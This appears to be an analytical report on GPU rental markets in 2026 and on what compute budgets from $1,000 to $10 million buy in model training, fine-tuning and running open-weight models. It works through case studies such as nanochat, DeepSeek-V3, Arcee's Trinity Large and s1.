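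The mix of providers makes an even larger difference. On 5 May 2026, CCIR's *Reference Rates for GPU Compute Markets* (2026) put an H100-hour at $6.88, $3.29 or $2.57, depending on the tier of provider. Silicon Data separates neoclouds from hyperscalers for this reason. Its undated guide, *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, gives about $2.60 an hour for an H100 at a neocloud. An index that mixes the two groups can move when its membership changes, even if no provider changes its price. SemiAnalysis designed its composite to resist such jumps.

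The price also depends on contract length and whether the rental can be interrupted. In the second half of 2023, the SemiAnalysis composite was more than twice the price of a one-year contract for the same chip. Platts publishes 16 prices a day, covering on-demand and interruptible rental of the H100, H200, B200 and B300, each in dollars per GPU-hour and per million output tokens (吳, 2026, *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*). The implied prices in the November column are calculated from other data rather than taken directly from rentals. EconoTimes does not explain the calculation or name the company behind it, so those figures are the least certain in the table.

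None of this fully explains why SemiAnalysis has the lowest B200 price. Its extra weight on hyperscalers, which charge more, should raise its figure. A likelier cause is that its index lags the market. SemiAnalysis builds its B200 index from collected prices without a contract survey, rejects implausible jumps, and reuses a provider's last price for a limited time when new data is missing. When prices rise quickly, these methods would produce a lower figure than one based on the latest deals.

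The three B200 prices differ by about a third, which is too little to move a buyer from one of the five budgets to the next. The difference matters more to someone about to sign a contract, who should compare the offered price with an index for the same chip, contract length and kind of provider.

### The market splits in late 2026

Contract prices for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November, according to SemiAnalysis data in 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). This was the first monthly fall on record for most types of contract. The GB300 combines 72 B300-generation chips in a rack with very fast links between them.

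For most of 2026, the largest AI companies and hyperscalers took nearly all new chips on contracts of up to five years, leaving very little for anyone who wanted a shorter term. In late 2026, new supply began to reach these customers. An Nvidia programme with smaller cloud companies is adding more than 600 megawatts of data-centre capacity, mostly for contracts of one to three years. SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts and plans to rent out part of it, and a November export rule freed about 300 megawatts that foreign customers had been using. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reports that some AI start-ups are also renting out servers, having committed to more than they could use.

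SpaceX had already lowered its prices for small customers, according to a SemiAnalysis client report described by Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026). Rents for smaller Blackwell clusters fell from $15–15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–12, about what SpaceX's biggest customers already paid. Small customers had been paying up to 50% more for the same kind of chip. SpaceX was also offering H200s from early 2027 at about $5 per GPU-hour, below the market price of $6.53, because Anthropic did not plan to renew its lease on about 50,000 of them.

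Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, responded to the SemiAnalysis figures by saying that rents were still rising sharply for large clusters with fast links but falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs that did not need fast links. The investor Gavin Baker put the threshold lower, saying that buyers could not find enough clusters of 1,024 GPUs or more even when they offered more than November prices, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026).

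Musk and Baker both have a stake in the answer, since SpaceX rents out GPUs and Baker invested early in Nvidia. SemiAnalysis also found buyers who could reserve up to 20,000 GB300s from February 2027 and negotiate the price, which is evidence against a general shortage of large clusters. The delivery date may explain the difference, because Musk was looking for GB300s that were already running. Those may well be scarce even while sellers compete to rent out capacity for the following year.

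Forecasts of rents in 2027 differ widely. Akash Network expects rents for newer chips to rise 10% to 20%, while the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner expects them to reach hundreds of dollars an hour as AI speeds up its own development. Neither is neutral, since Akash sells GPU time and Aschenbrenner has large investments in AI. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* instead reports a sudden surplus at the end of November, which suggests lower rents. Ornn's B300 price had fallen 24% since mid-October, though its B200 price was still far above its summer level.

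### Renting 8, 64, 512 or 1,500 GPUs

The monthly costs below are for GPUs running around the clock, at $2.74 to $3.53 an hour for an H100 and $6.62 to $8.92 for a B200.

| GPUs | Servers of eight | H100s for a month | B200s for a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | $16,000–21,000 | $39,000–52,000 |
| 64 | 8 | $130,000–165,000 | $310,000–420,000 |
| 512 | 64 | $1.0–1.3 million | $2.5–3.3 million |
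| 1,500 | 188 | $3.0–3.9 million | $7.2–9.8 million |

Eight GPUs fit in one server, which already has the fast links that training needs. A customer can rent a server by the hour from a neocloud, rent an interruptible one from a marketplace, or apply for a quota at a hyperscaler. The customer doesn't need a contract and can try another provider if one is sold out. The main risk for a long project is a repeat of early 2026, when on-demand GPUs ran out everywhere.

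To train one model on 64 GPUs in the usual way, a customer needs eight servers in the same building with a fast network between them. Sixty-four GPUs from different marketplace hosts cost less but cannot be used this way. A cluster of eight connected servers was hard to rent in early 2026. By December it had become easier, because small clusters were getting cheaper and start-ups had spare servers to sublet. A customer who needs the GPUs for only a few weeks may still have trouble, because most large neoclouds prefer contracts of a year or more.

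A customer ordering 512 GPUs usually has to negotiate. Renting 512 H100s for three months at $2.74 per GPU-hour costs $3.1 million, and a 25% advance would be about $770,000. Customers can avoid a long contract by using Amazon's Capacity Blocks, which let them reserve up to 64 servers for fixed dates and pay in advance. The order is half the size at which Baker sees a shortage, but a team that trains one model on all 512 GPUs needs fast links between them and cannot count on the price cuts Musk described.

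How easily a team can rent 1,500 GPUs depends on what it will use them for. Running finished models or many separate experiments doesn't require all the GPUs to be in one place, so the team can split the order among several providers and benefit from falling prices. To train a single model, it needs tightly linked GPUs, and at that size it competes with AI companies for clusters that Baker says are scarce even at a premium. It is also a small customer for sellers whose biggest contracts cover 24,000 GPUs or more. It may get a better price by waiting for the capacity due in 2027. Renting 1,500 H100s for three months at $2.74 an hour each would cost about $9 million, which would leave a team with $10 million little for anything else.

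## How much training does each budget buy?

At the reference rate, a hobbyist with $1,000 can buy about as much compute as Google used in 2018 to train BERT-Large, an early language model. A team with $10 million can buy slightly more compute than the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest open-weight models of late 2024. These sums pay for training from scratch, but adapting an existing model can cost as little as $20.

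### Five budgets and five past models

| Budget | FLOP, low case | FLOP, reference rate | FLOP, high case | Past model with similar training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1.8×10^20 | **4.2×10^20** | 8.3×10^20 | BERT-Large, Google, 2018 (5.3×10^20) |
| $10,000 | 1.8×10^21 | **4.2×10^21** | 8.3×10^21 | RoBERTa-Large, Facebook, 2019 (4.3×10^21) |
| $100,000 | 1.8×10^22 | **4.2×10^22** | 8.3×10^22 | T5-11B, Google, 2019 (3.3×10^22) |
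| $1 million | 1.8×10^23 | **4.2×10^23** | 8.3×10^23 | GPT-3, OpenAI, 2020 (3.1×10^23) |
| $10 million | 1.8×10^24 | **4.2×10^24** | 8.3×10^24 | DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek, 2024 (3.3×10^24) |

The low case assumes 15% utilisation at $3 an hour and the high case 35% at $1.50, which are the ends of the ranges that Denain and Wu use. In late 2026 only a few marketplace offers are as cheap as $1.50, and they rarely suit a large training run. The high case is therefore closer to a well-negotiated contract from 2025 than to anything a new customer can get now.

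The figures for the four older models come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper in which OpenAI introduced GPT-3. The figure for DeepSeek-V3 follows from the usual rule, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

6 × 3.7×10^10 × 1.48×10^13 ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP

Some other well-known models fall between GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V3 in training compute. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla at about 5.5×10^23 FLOP each, and Google's PaLM at 2.5×10^24. At the reference rate, training Gopher or Chinchilla would cost about $1.3 million, and training PaLM about $6 million.

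These models match the budgets only in compute. Training methods and data have improved so much that a $750,000 run in 2026 using as much compute as GPT-3 would produce a far better model.

The buyer also has to decide how to divide the compute between a larger model and more text. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion training tokens, or about 19 tokens per parameter, and 20 is still a common starting point. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run takes 120 × parameters² FLOP. A budget of $1,000 pays for a model of 1.9 billion parameters trained on 37 billion tokens, and $10 million pays for 190 billion parameters and 3.7 trillion tokens. Ten times the money buys a model only about three times as large, because the amount of text has to grow too. Many developers train a smaller model on far more text because a smaller model costs less to run.

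Developers have already trained hundreds of models at the upper end of the table. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP by May 2025. A run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $240,000 at the reference rate. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for identifying models that pose "systemic risks". A run that large would cost $24 million, and even the high case for a $10 million budget falls slightly short of it.

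### DeepSeek-V3 as a check on the table

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million GPU-hours at an assumed rent of $2 per hour. The main training phase took 2.664 million hours on H800s. Training the model to handle longer texts took 119,000 hours, and post-training, which turned it into a chat assistant, took 5,000.

Dividing the FLOP of the main phase by the GPU time gives the working speed of each chip:

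3.3×10^24 ÷ (2.664×10^6 × 3,600) ≈ 3.4×10^14 FLOP/s

This is 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak, the same utilisation as in the reference rate. The close match is partly luck, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, where the chip's peak is twice as high. Measured against that peak, utilisation is only 17%. At the reference rate the main phase would cost $7.9 million, compared with $5.3 million in DeepSeek's accounts. Almost all of the difference comes from the hourly price.

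A less skilled team would probably get less out of the same chips. DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own software to keep the GPUs calculating while data moved between servers, and they used 8-bit training, which nobody had publicly shown to work on such a large model.

The $5.6 million also leaves out much of what DeepSeek spent. The company said it excluded earlier research and trial runs, and it doesn't include salaries. It assumes rented GPUs, although DeepSeek describes the cluster of 2,048 H800s it trained on as its own. At $31,000 each, the 2025 price of an H100, that many chips would cost $63 million. The post-training figure of 5,000 GPU-hours also looks incomplete, because DeepSeek used one of its R1 reasoning models as a teacher in that phase, and 5,000 hours could hardly have been enough to train the teacher too.

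### nanochat: GPT-2 for $73

GPT-2, OpenAI's best language model in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it for a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips, and the training cost about $43,000 at $8 per chip-hour. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy (2026) reported matching it for $73 with nanochat, a small free program he maintains that trains a chat model from start to finish. In January 2026, nanochat passed GPT-2's score after about three hours on one server of eight H100s, rented for $24 an hour.

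The first version of nanochat, from October 2025, took about 12 hours to do this, at a cost of $290 (Willison, 2025, *nanochat*). The records since then come from nanochat's *Leaderboard*, and their costs are calculated at $24 an hour.

| Date (2026) | Hours | Cost | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | $73 | Starting point |
| 2 February | 2.91 | $70 | 8-bit arithmetic |
| 5 February | 2.76 | $66 | More text in each training step |
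| 3 March | 2.02 | $48 | New dataset, ClimbMix from Nvidia |
| 9 March | 1.80 | $43 | Improvements found by an AI agent |

Apidog's *Train your own ChatGPT*, a software company's blog post, lists a later record of 1.65 hours.

Karpathy credits the fall since 2019 to better chips, software, algorithms and data. Of the changes made in 2026, the new dataset saved the most time, cutting more than a quarter from the previous record. He had tried several others without success. For the 9 March record, an AI agent ran experiments on a smaller model without human help, and its changes also worked on the full-sized one.

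The January run took 4.3×10^19 FLOP, a fifth of what OpenAI used for the smallest version of GPT-3 (125 million parameters). It would cost $104 at the reference rate, but the actual cost was lower because the run reached about 50% utilisation. A hobbyist with $1,000 could repeat it 13 times at the January cost or 23 times at the March cost.

The score that nanochat has to beat is called CORE. *DataComp-LM* (2024) introduced it as a measure that gives steady results even for small models. It combines 22 tests, including school science questions, trivia and choosing the most sensible ending for a short passage. The accuracy on each test goes through a formula that gives 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect result:

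test score = (accuracy − guessing accuracy) ÷ (1 − guessing accuracy)

CORE is the average of the 22 test scores. The version nanochat uses has 91,037 questions, according to *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026). GPT-2 scores 0.2565, about a quarter of the way from random guessing to a perfect score. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, that would mean answering 44% correctly.

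Scores vary between runs of the same recipe. Karpathy ran the 3 March recipe seven times and got scores from 0.251 to 0.268. The average was just above GPT-2's score, but three runs fell below it. The 9 March recipe is more likely to beat GPT-2's score, with an average of 0.269 over five runs.

These models are very weak by modern standards. Willison called a sample conversation with the $100 version from October "almost coherent". A model like this can write a simple story, but it often gets facts wrong and makes things up. nanochat is therefore good evidence that hobbyists can now afford to train a language model, though it doesn't show much about what they could do with it.

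The $73 covers only the training steps, not testing the model, preparing the data or running the many experiments that produced the recipe. Anyone can download the recipe for free, so later users do not have to pay to repeat those experiments.

### How many GPUs at once

A larger budget runs into a limit that nanochat avoids by fitting on one server. The number of GPUs a team needs depends on how soon it wants to finish:

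GPUs = budget ÷ (price per GPU-hour × hours)

For $10 million over 90 days, this gives 10,000,000 ÷ (3 × 2,160) ≈ 1,540 H100s, all working together on the same model.

| Budget | Finish in 30 days | Finish in 90 days | Finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 5 | 2 | less than 1 |
| $100,000 | 46 | 15 | 4 |
| $1 million | 460 | 154 | 38 |
| $10 million | 4,630 | 1,540 | 380 |

A team with $100,000 can finish a training run in three months on two ordinary servers. To spend $1 million on a run in the same time, it needs about 20 servers and a fast network between them. A $10 million run needs 193 servers, and clusters of that size were scarce in late 2026.

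Spreading the work over a year would cut the cluster to 380 GPUs, but the model might be out of date before it was finished. Lucas Atkins leads technology at the American start-up Arcee AI. He said in an early 2026 interview, Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*, that a large model takes about six months from first design to release, so a team that aims to match today's competitors will be behind by the time it finishes.

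Large clusters also waste more time. A fault in one server can stop the whole run, and if each server broke down once every 100 days, a run on 193 servers would stop about twice a day. Each GPU also needs enough text in every training step to stay busy, so a larger cluster needs larger steps. Beyond a certain size, which depends on the model and the training method, adding more text to each step teaches the model little more. For both reasons, training time doesn't keep falling in proportion to the number of GPUs.

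### Trinity Large: a small company near the top of the range

Arcee AI had 30 people and had raised just under $50 million when it trained Trinity Large, according to VentureBeat. The model, released in January 2026, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token. Arcee trained it on 17 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives 1.3×10^24 FLOP, which would cost $3.2 million at the reference rate.

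The project cost far more than that. Arcee AI's own account, *Trinity Large*, puts the total at $20 million, including compute, salaries, data and storage. This paid for four models over six months. VentureBeat attributes the whole $20 million to the training run for Trinity Large, but the company's breakdown is the better source.

The main training phase took 33 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300s, or 1.62 million GPU-hours. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) also describes two smaller models, Trinity Mini and Trinity Nano, and Atkins gave their training times in the interview. These figures are enough to estimate utilisation, measured against each chip's 16-bit peak (about 2.25×10^15 FLOP/s for the B300).

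| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP | GPUs and time | Estimated utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Nano | 1 billion | 10 trillion | 6×10^22 | 512 H200s, just over 30 days | 5% |
| Trinity Mini | 3 billion | 10 trillion | 1.8×10^23 | 512 H200s, about 45 days | 9% |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3×10^24 | 2,048 B300s, 33 days | 10% |

All three figures are below the 15% in the low case. The true values are somewhat higher, because the rule of thumb leaves out attention and Arcee started both smaller models on fewer than 512 GPUs. Most of the shortfall probably comes from the design of the models. In Trinity Large, each token passes through only 4 of 256 sub-networks, plus one that all tokens share, so the GPUs spend much of their time moving data instead of calculating. At $3 an hour, Trinity Mini's GPU time would cost about $1.7 million, compared with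 $430,000 at the reference rate. A team planning a model with so few active parameters should expect to pay several times the table's price per FLOP. The design can still be worth the money, since it gives the team a much larger model for the same amount of arithmetic.

The GPU time for Trinity Large is 1.62 million B300 hours. A $10 million budget covers that if a B300 costs less than $6.17 an hour, which depends on the date. At the November 2026 price of $10.85, the GPU time would cost $17.6 million.

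Besides the cost, Arcee had trouble finding enough hardware and keeping the training run stable. It had 64 H100s before this project, and Atkins said it took "quite a while" to find the large cluster. The B300s were new and produced intermittent faults, so Arcee kept spare servers ready and set an alarm to sound if three minutes passed without a completed training step. Early runs became unstable because the model distributed tokens unevenly among its sub-networks, and the team had to change both the method and the model's design. The company's account says it didn't have "infinite retries". It avoided 8-bit training because it was already trying many new things, and another might have made a failure hard to diagnose.

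Much of the text came from other AI models. DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, generated more than 8 trillion tokens for the project, mostly by having models rewrite existing web pages. The training FLOP do not include the GPU compute this took. If the rewriting model had 8 billion parameters, for example, writing 8 trillion tokens would take 1.3×10^23 FLOP, a tenth as much as training Trinity Large.

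The first public version performed about as well as Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had released nine months earlier, in April 2025. It scored higher on a general knowledge test and a mathematics competition, and lower on graduate-level science questions. A company of 30 people trained it, but spent twice the largest budget in the table.

### Fine-tuning an existing model

Most small teams don't need to train a model from scratch. They can instead fine-tune one, which means continuing to train a finished model on a small set of new examples. Fine-tuning also takes six FLOP per parameter per token, but uses thousands or millions of times less text.

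An extreme example is s1, from January 2025. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, wanted the simplest way to turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They collected 59,029 hard questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning and an answer for each.
2. They removed questions that either of two smaller models could already solve, then chose 1,000 that covered 50 subjects and tended to need long reasoning.
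3. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on those 1,000 examples.
4. When the finished model tried to stop thinking too early, they added the word "Wait" to its reasoning, which often led it to check its work and correct a mistake.

The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven GPU-hours. That would cost about $21 at $3 per GPU-hour, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) also puts the cost at a few tens of dollars. The original model solved 8 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. The fine-tuned model solved 15, or 17 with the "Wait" technique. OpenAI's o1-preview, which had popularized reasoning models a few months earlier, scored 44.6%, or about 13 problems.

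A test of thirty problems is small, but the model also improved from 84% to 93% on a set of 500 mathematics problems. Its gains were less impressive on graduate-level science questions, where it rose from 49% to 60%, below o1-preview's 73%. Only 53.6% of the 1,000 training examples had correct answers, so the model probably learned how to work through problems more than it learned new facts.

The $21 leaves out most of what went into s1. The researchers had Gemini answer all 59,029 questions, and they ran many comparisons to find which examples worked best. Models trained on 1,000 examples chosen at random, or by length or variety alone, scored about 30 points worse on AIME on average. A model trained on the full set was not much better than s1, and training it would cost about $1,200 at the same price per example.

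The largest expense missing from the s1 fine-tuning cost is training the base model. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on about 18 trillion tokens. For the model with 32 billion parameters, that comes to 3.5×10^24 FLOP, which would cost more than $8 million at the reference rate, roughly 400,000 times as much as the fine-tuning. The s1 team could spend so little because Alibaba had released the base model for free.

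Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview* (2026) reports that the company turned its own base model, Trinity Large, into a chat assistant by training it on 20 billion tokens, about 1/850 of the text in the main phase. This training takes 1.6×10^21 FLOP and would cost $3,700 at the reference rate, or about $13,000 if an H100 reached only 10% utilisation.

Anyone can download the base model and attempt the same, but they would need a cluster. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, training all of Trinity Large takes 6,400 gigabytes of memory, or at least 80 H100s. At 35% utilisation, 80 H100s would finish in about 16 hours. Training only a small add-on would take little enough memory to fit on two servers.

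### Reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on examples needs a source of good answers, such as a stronger model to copy, but reinforcement learning can do without one. The model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of reasoning more likely. This works best where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming.

It costs more because the model has to write all those attempts itself. Writing a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and learning from it takes another 6. Suppose a team gives a model of 32 billion parameters 10,000 problems, with 16 attempts at each and 8,000 tokens per attempt. The total is 1.28 billion tokens and

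8 × 3.2×10^10 × 1.28×10^9 ≈ 3.3×10^20 FLOP.

At the reference rate this would cost about $800. However, GPU utilisation is lower when generating text than in ordinary training. Denain and Wu give 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. At 10% the example costs $2,800, and at 1% it costs $28,000. A real project would also need several trial runs, but it could still fit within a $100,000 budget.

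Arcee's results suggest how much this later training can add. The first public version of Trinity Large, with only light post-training, scored 24% on the 2025 AIME. Atkins said an unfinished reasoning version of the same model was already scoring in the mid-eighties, and Arcee planned another month of reinforcement learning before releasing it.

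## What can individuals do by running open models instead of training them?

Someone with a single gaming card can run a model about as capable as the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier, according to an Epoch AI comparison with data up to August 2025. A small team that rents a server can get closer to the frontier. In late 2026, eight B300 GPUs rented for about $87 an hour. They can run almost 400 copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, on coding work at once.

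### Training that someone else paid for

Anyone who downloads a model gets the benefit of its training without paying for the compute. Moonshot, a Chinese company, used about 5.8×10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, by Epoch AI's estimate, and released the parameters in January 2026. That much compute would cost $14 million at the reference rate, more than the largest of the five budgets. Training OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took 4.9×10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $12 million at the same rate.

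Running a model takes far less compute than training it. Kimi K2.5 uses about 32 billion parameters for each token, so each token takes 6.4×10^10 FLOP. A user would have to generate 90 trillion tokens to match the compute Moonshot used to train the model.

Users of an open model get a finished model that they can adapt by fine-tuning, but they cannot cheaply make it much better. To get a much better model, they depend on a company releasing its next one openly too.

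### What has to fit in memory

For a single user, memory speed usually sets how fast a model can write. The memory must also be large enough for everything the model needs:

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + KV cache + overhead

The KV cache stores intermediate results from the attention step for every token so far, so the chip doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. The cache grows with the length of the text. Overhead is working space for the software, about 2 GB.

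Quantisation shrinks the first term by storing the parameters in fewer bits. To go from 16 bits to 4, a program splits the parameters into small groups, rounds each parameter to one of 16 levels, and stores a scaling factor for each group so that the levels cover that group's range. Including the scaling factors, each parameter takes about 0.54 bytes on average, the figure Epoch AI uses, compared with 2 bytes at 16 bits. The chip also has less to read, so its maximum text-generation speed rises almost fourfold. Rounding reduces accuracy, usually by a small amount at 4 bits, but the loss grows quickly below that.

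For a model of 30 billion parameters at 4 bits, the parameters take up

30×10^9 × 0.54 ≈ 16 GB.

Epoch AI allows about 7 GB for the cache of an 8,000-token text, which brings the total to about 25 GB with overhead. That fits in an RTX 5090's 32 GB of memory but not in a 4090's 24 GB. On the same assumptions, the largest model that fits has about 40 billion parameters on the 5090 and 27 billion on the 4090. An RTX PRO 6000, with 96 GB, could hold a model with about 160 billion.

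Longer texts change the result. Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens before they finish an answer, and Epoch AI estimates that the cache would then need about 16 GB. The 30-billion-parameter model would no longer fit on a 5090. This estimate is cautious, because many newer models share cached results between parts of the attention step. The cache per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number,

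where the 2 stands for the two sets of numbers, called keys and values, that attention stores. Qwen2.5-32B, the model behind s1, has 64 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128. At one byte per number it needs 0.13 megabytes per token, less than a sixth of what Epoch AI assumes. With a text of 88,000 tokens it would just fit on a 5090.

A trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter needs 540 GB for its parameters alone, as much memory as 17 RTX 5090s have. That is slightly too big for the largest Mac Studio, though storing the model at about 3.5 bits per parameter would make it fit, with some loss of quality. DeepSeek V4 Pro is larger, with roughly 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*.

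| Model size | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Hardware that can hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 16 GB | One RTX 5090 |
| 501 billion (Beam) | 1,002 GB | 501 GB | 271 GB | A 512 GB Mac Studio, or four H100s |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 540 GB | Eight H100s |
| 1.6 trillion (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 3,200 GB | 1,600 GB | 864 GB | Eight H200s |

Mixture-of-experts designs reduce how much data the chip has to read for each token, but not how much memory the model needs. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion for each token. At 4 bits it occupies 19 GB, but the chip reads only 1.6 GB per token. An RTX 5090's memory speed would allow at most about 1,100 tokens a second, compared with 95 for an ordinary model of the same total size, though real speeds are well below both limits. The design suits machines with plenty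 of slow memory, such as the DGX Spark. On a gaming card, where memory capacity is the tighter limit, it trades some quality for speed. Epoch AI notes that such models perform worse than ordinary ones with the same total number of parameters, though better than those with the same number of active parameters.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that rates chips for inference by their memory and links as well as their FLOP/s. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that, by this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

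### How far behind is a model on a gaming card?

Epoch AI estimated how far open models that run on a home computer lag behind the frontier. It included models small enough for the best gaming card of the time, which meant up to 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and up to 40 billion after the RTX 5090 came out. It fitted one trend line to the scores of the best of these models by release date and another to the scores of the best models of any kind. The lag is the average gap in time between the two lines.

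| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between pairs of answers | 12.4 months |

OpenAI's o1, for example, scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024. Seven months later, EXAONE 4.0 32B, an LG model that fits on a 5090, scored 74%.

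The first three results are not independent, because the Artificial Analysis index includes the other two tests. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. LM Arena, which may be harder to tune for, gives the longest lag. But small models were catching up there, gaining 125 points a year while the frontier gained 80.

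More recent scores allow a rough update. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI gives Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, which Alibaba released in February 2026, an ECI score of 144.9. OpenAI's o3 had reached 147.3 in April 2025, so the lag was at least ten months. That estimate is uncertain because Epoch AI's range for the Qwen model runs from 141 to 151, and the closed models with scores in that range include both o3-mini from January 2025 and GPT-5 from August 2025. The score also comes from the version that Alibaba hosts, which may perform differently from a 4-bit copy run at home.

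If a lag of ten months still held in December 2026, a gaming card could run a model comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, both released in February. This extrapolates from one model and could easily be off by several months in either direction.

Epoch AI attributes the short lag to fast growth in the training compute of open models, distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a larger one) and better graphics cards. Graphics cards for home users have stopped improving, however, and the best gaming card is still the 5090. Any further gains on that card have to come from better models of the same size.

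### How far behind are the best open models?

Users who can rent a server can run models with more than 40 billion parameters. Using scores up to May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of any size had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months on the ECI since January. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The same scores are also consistent with a longer estimate. OpenAI took more than eight months to gain those 8 points, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Individual open models also took longer than four months to catch up. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, almost six months after GPT-5 reached 150.0. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5.

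Open developers can close the gap with frontier models without using as much compute. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored 147.4, slightly less than Kimi K2.5. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of Grok 4's training compute is 5×10^26 FLOP, 86 times as much as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5 six months later.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026). They divided the history of language models into three eras, tested models on the benchmarks that mattered in each, and measured how long open models took to match the era's first strong closed model. In the reasoning era this took 8.5 months, from OpenAI's o1-preview to an updated DeepSeek R1. In the era of agents, which began in late 2025, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, overtook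 GPT-5.2 after 6 months. The catch-up time roughly halved with each new era.

This method measures how long open models take to catch up with one particular model, while labs keep releasing better ones. By the time Kimi K2.6 overtook Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Counting from the release date also leaves out the time labs spend testing a finished model before release. Cloutier and colleagues put that delay at 218 days for GPT-4 and, if training ended in mid-February 2026, about 114 days for Claude Fable 5. A lab's own staff may therefore be months further ahead than this method indicates.

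Later evidence on practical work is mixed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 the best open model on its index of hacking and cyber-defence skills, GLM-5.3, scored where closed models had been 6 to 7 months earlier. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their own combination of agent benchmarks, but they preferred Fable for daily work. They gave two reasons: Anthropic has built better products around its model, and developers can easily train a model on tasks that resemble public benchmarks.

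Usage suggests that open models lag closed ones by less than they used to. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek R1 in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding and agent tasks that have driven Anthropic's growth. In August, Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice as many as OpenAI's API processed at the end of March.

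Open models compare less favourably on revenue. China's six leading AI companies, which release many of the best open models, together earned about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. This is partly because their prices are lower and because other companies can host an open model without sharing the revenue. Overall, the evidence suggests that the best open models lag by about half a year, and by somewhat more on work that benchmarks measure poorly.

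### How many tokens and agents each budget buys

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) counts one agent as one continuously running session. Sessions on the same server can share one copy of the parameters, but each needs its own cache, and agents work with long texts. In the coding sessions that SemiAnalysis replays for its AgentX benchmark, half of the inputs were longer than 88,000 tokens and a tenth exceeded 272,000.

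Most of each input is the same as in the previous step. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that servers can reuse cached results for more than 95% of the input. The savings depend on having enough memory to keep the cache between steps.

In a second post titled *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, SemiAnalysis ran 384 sessions at once on eight B300s, with 3 terabytes of ordinary memory to hold some of the cache. The estimates below also assume:

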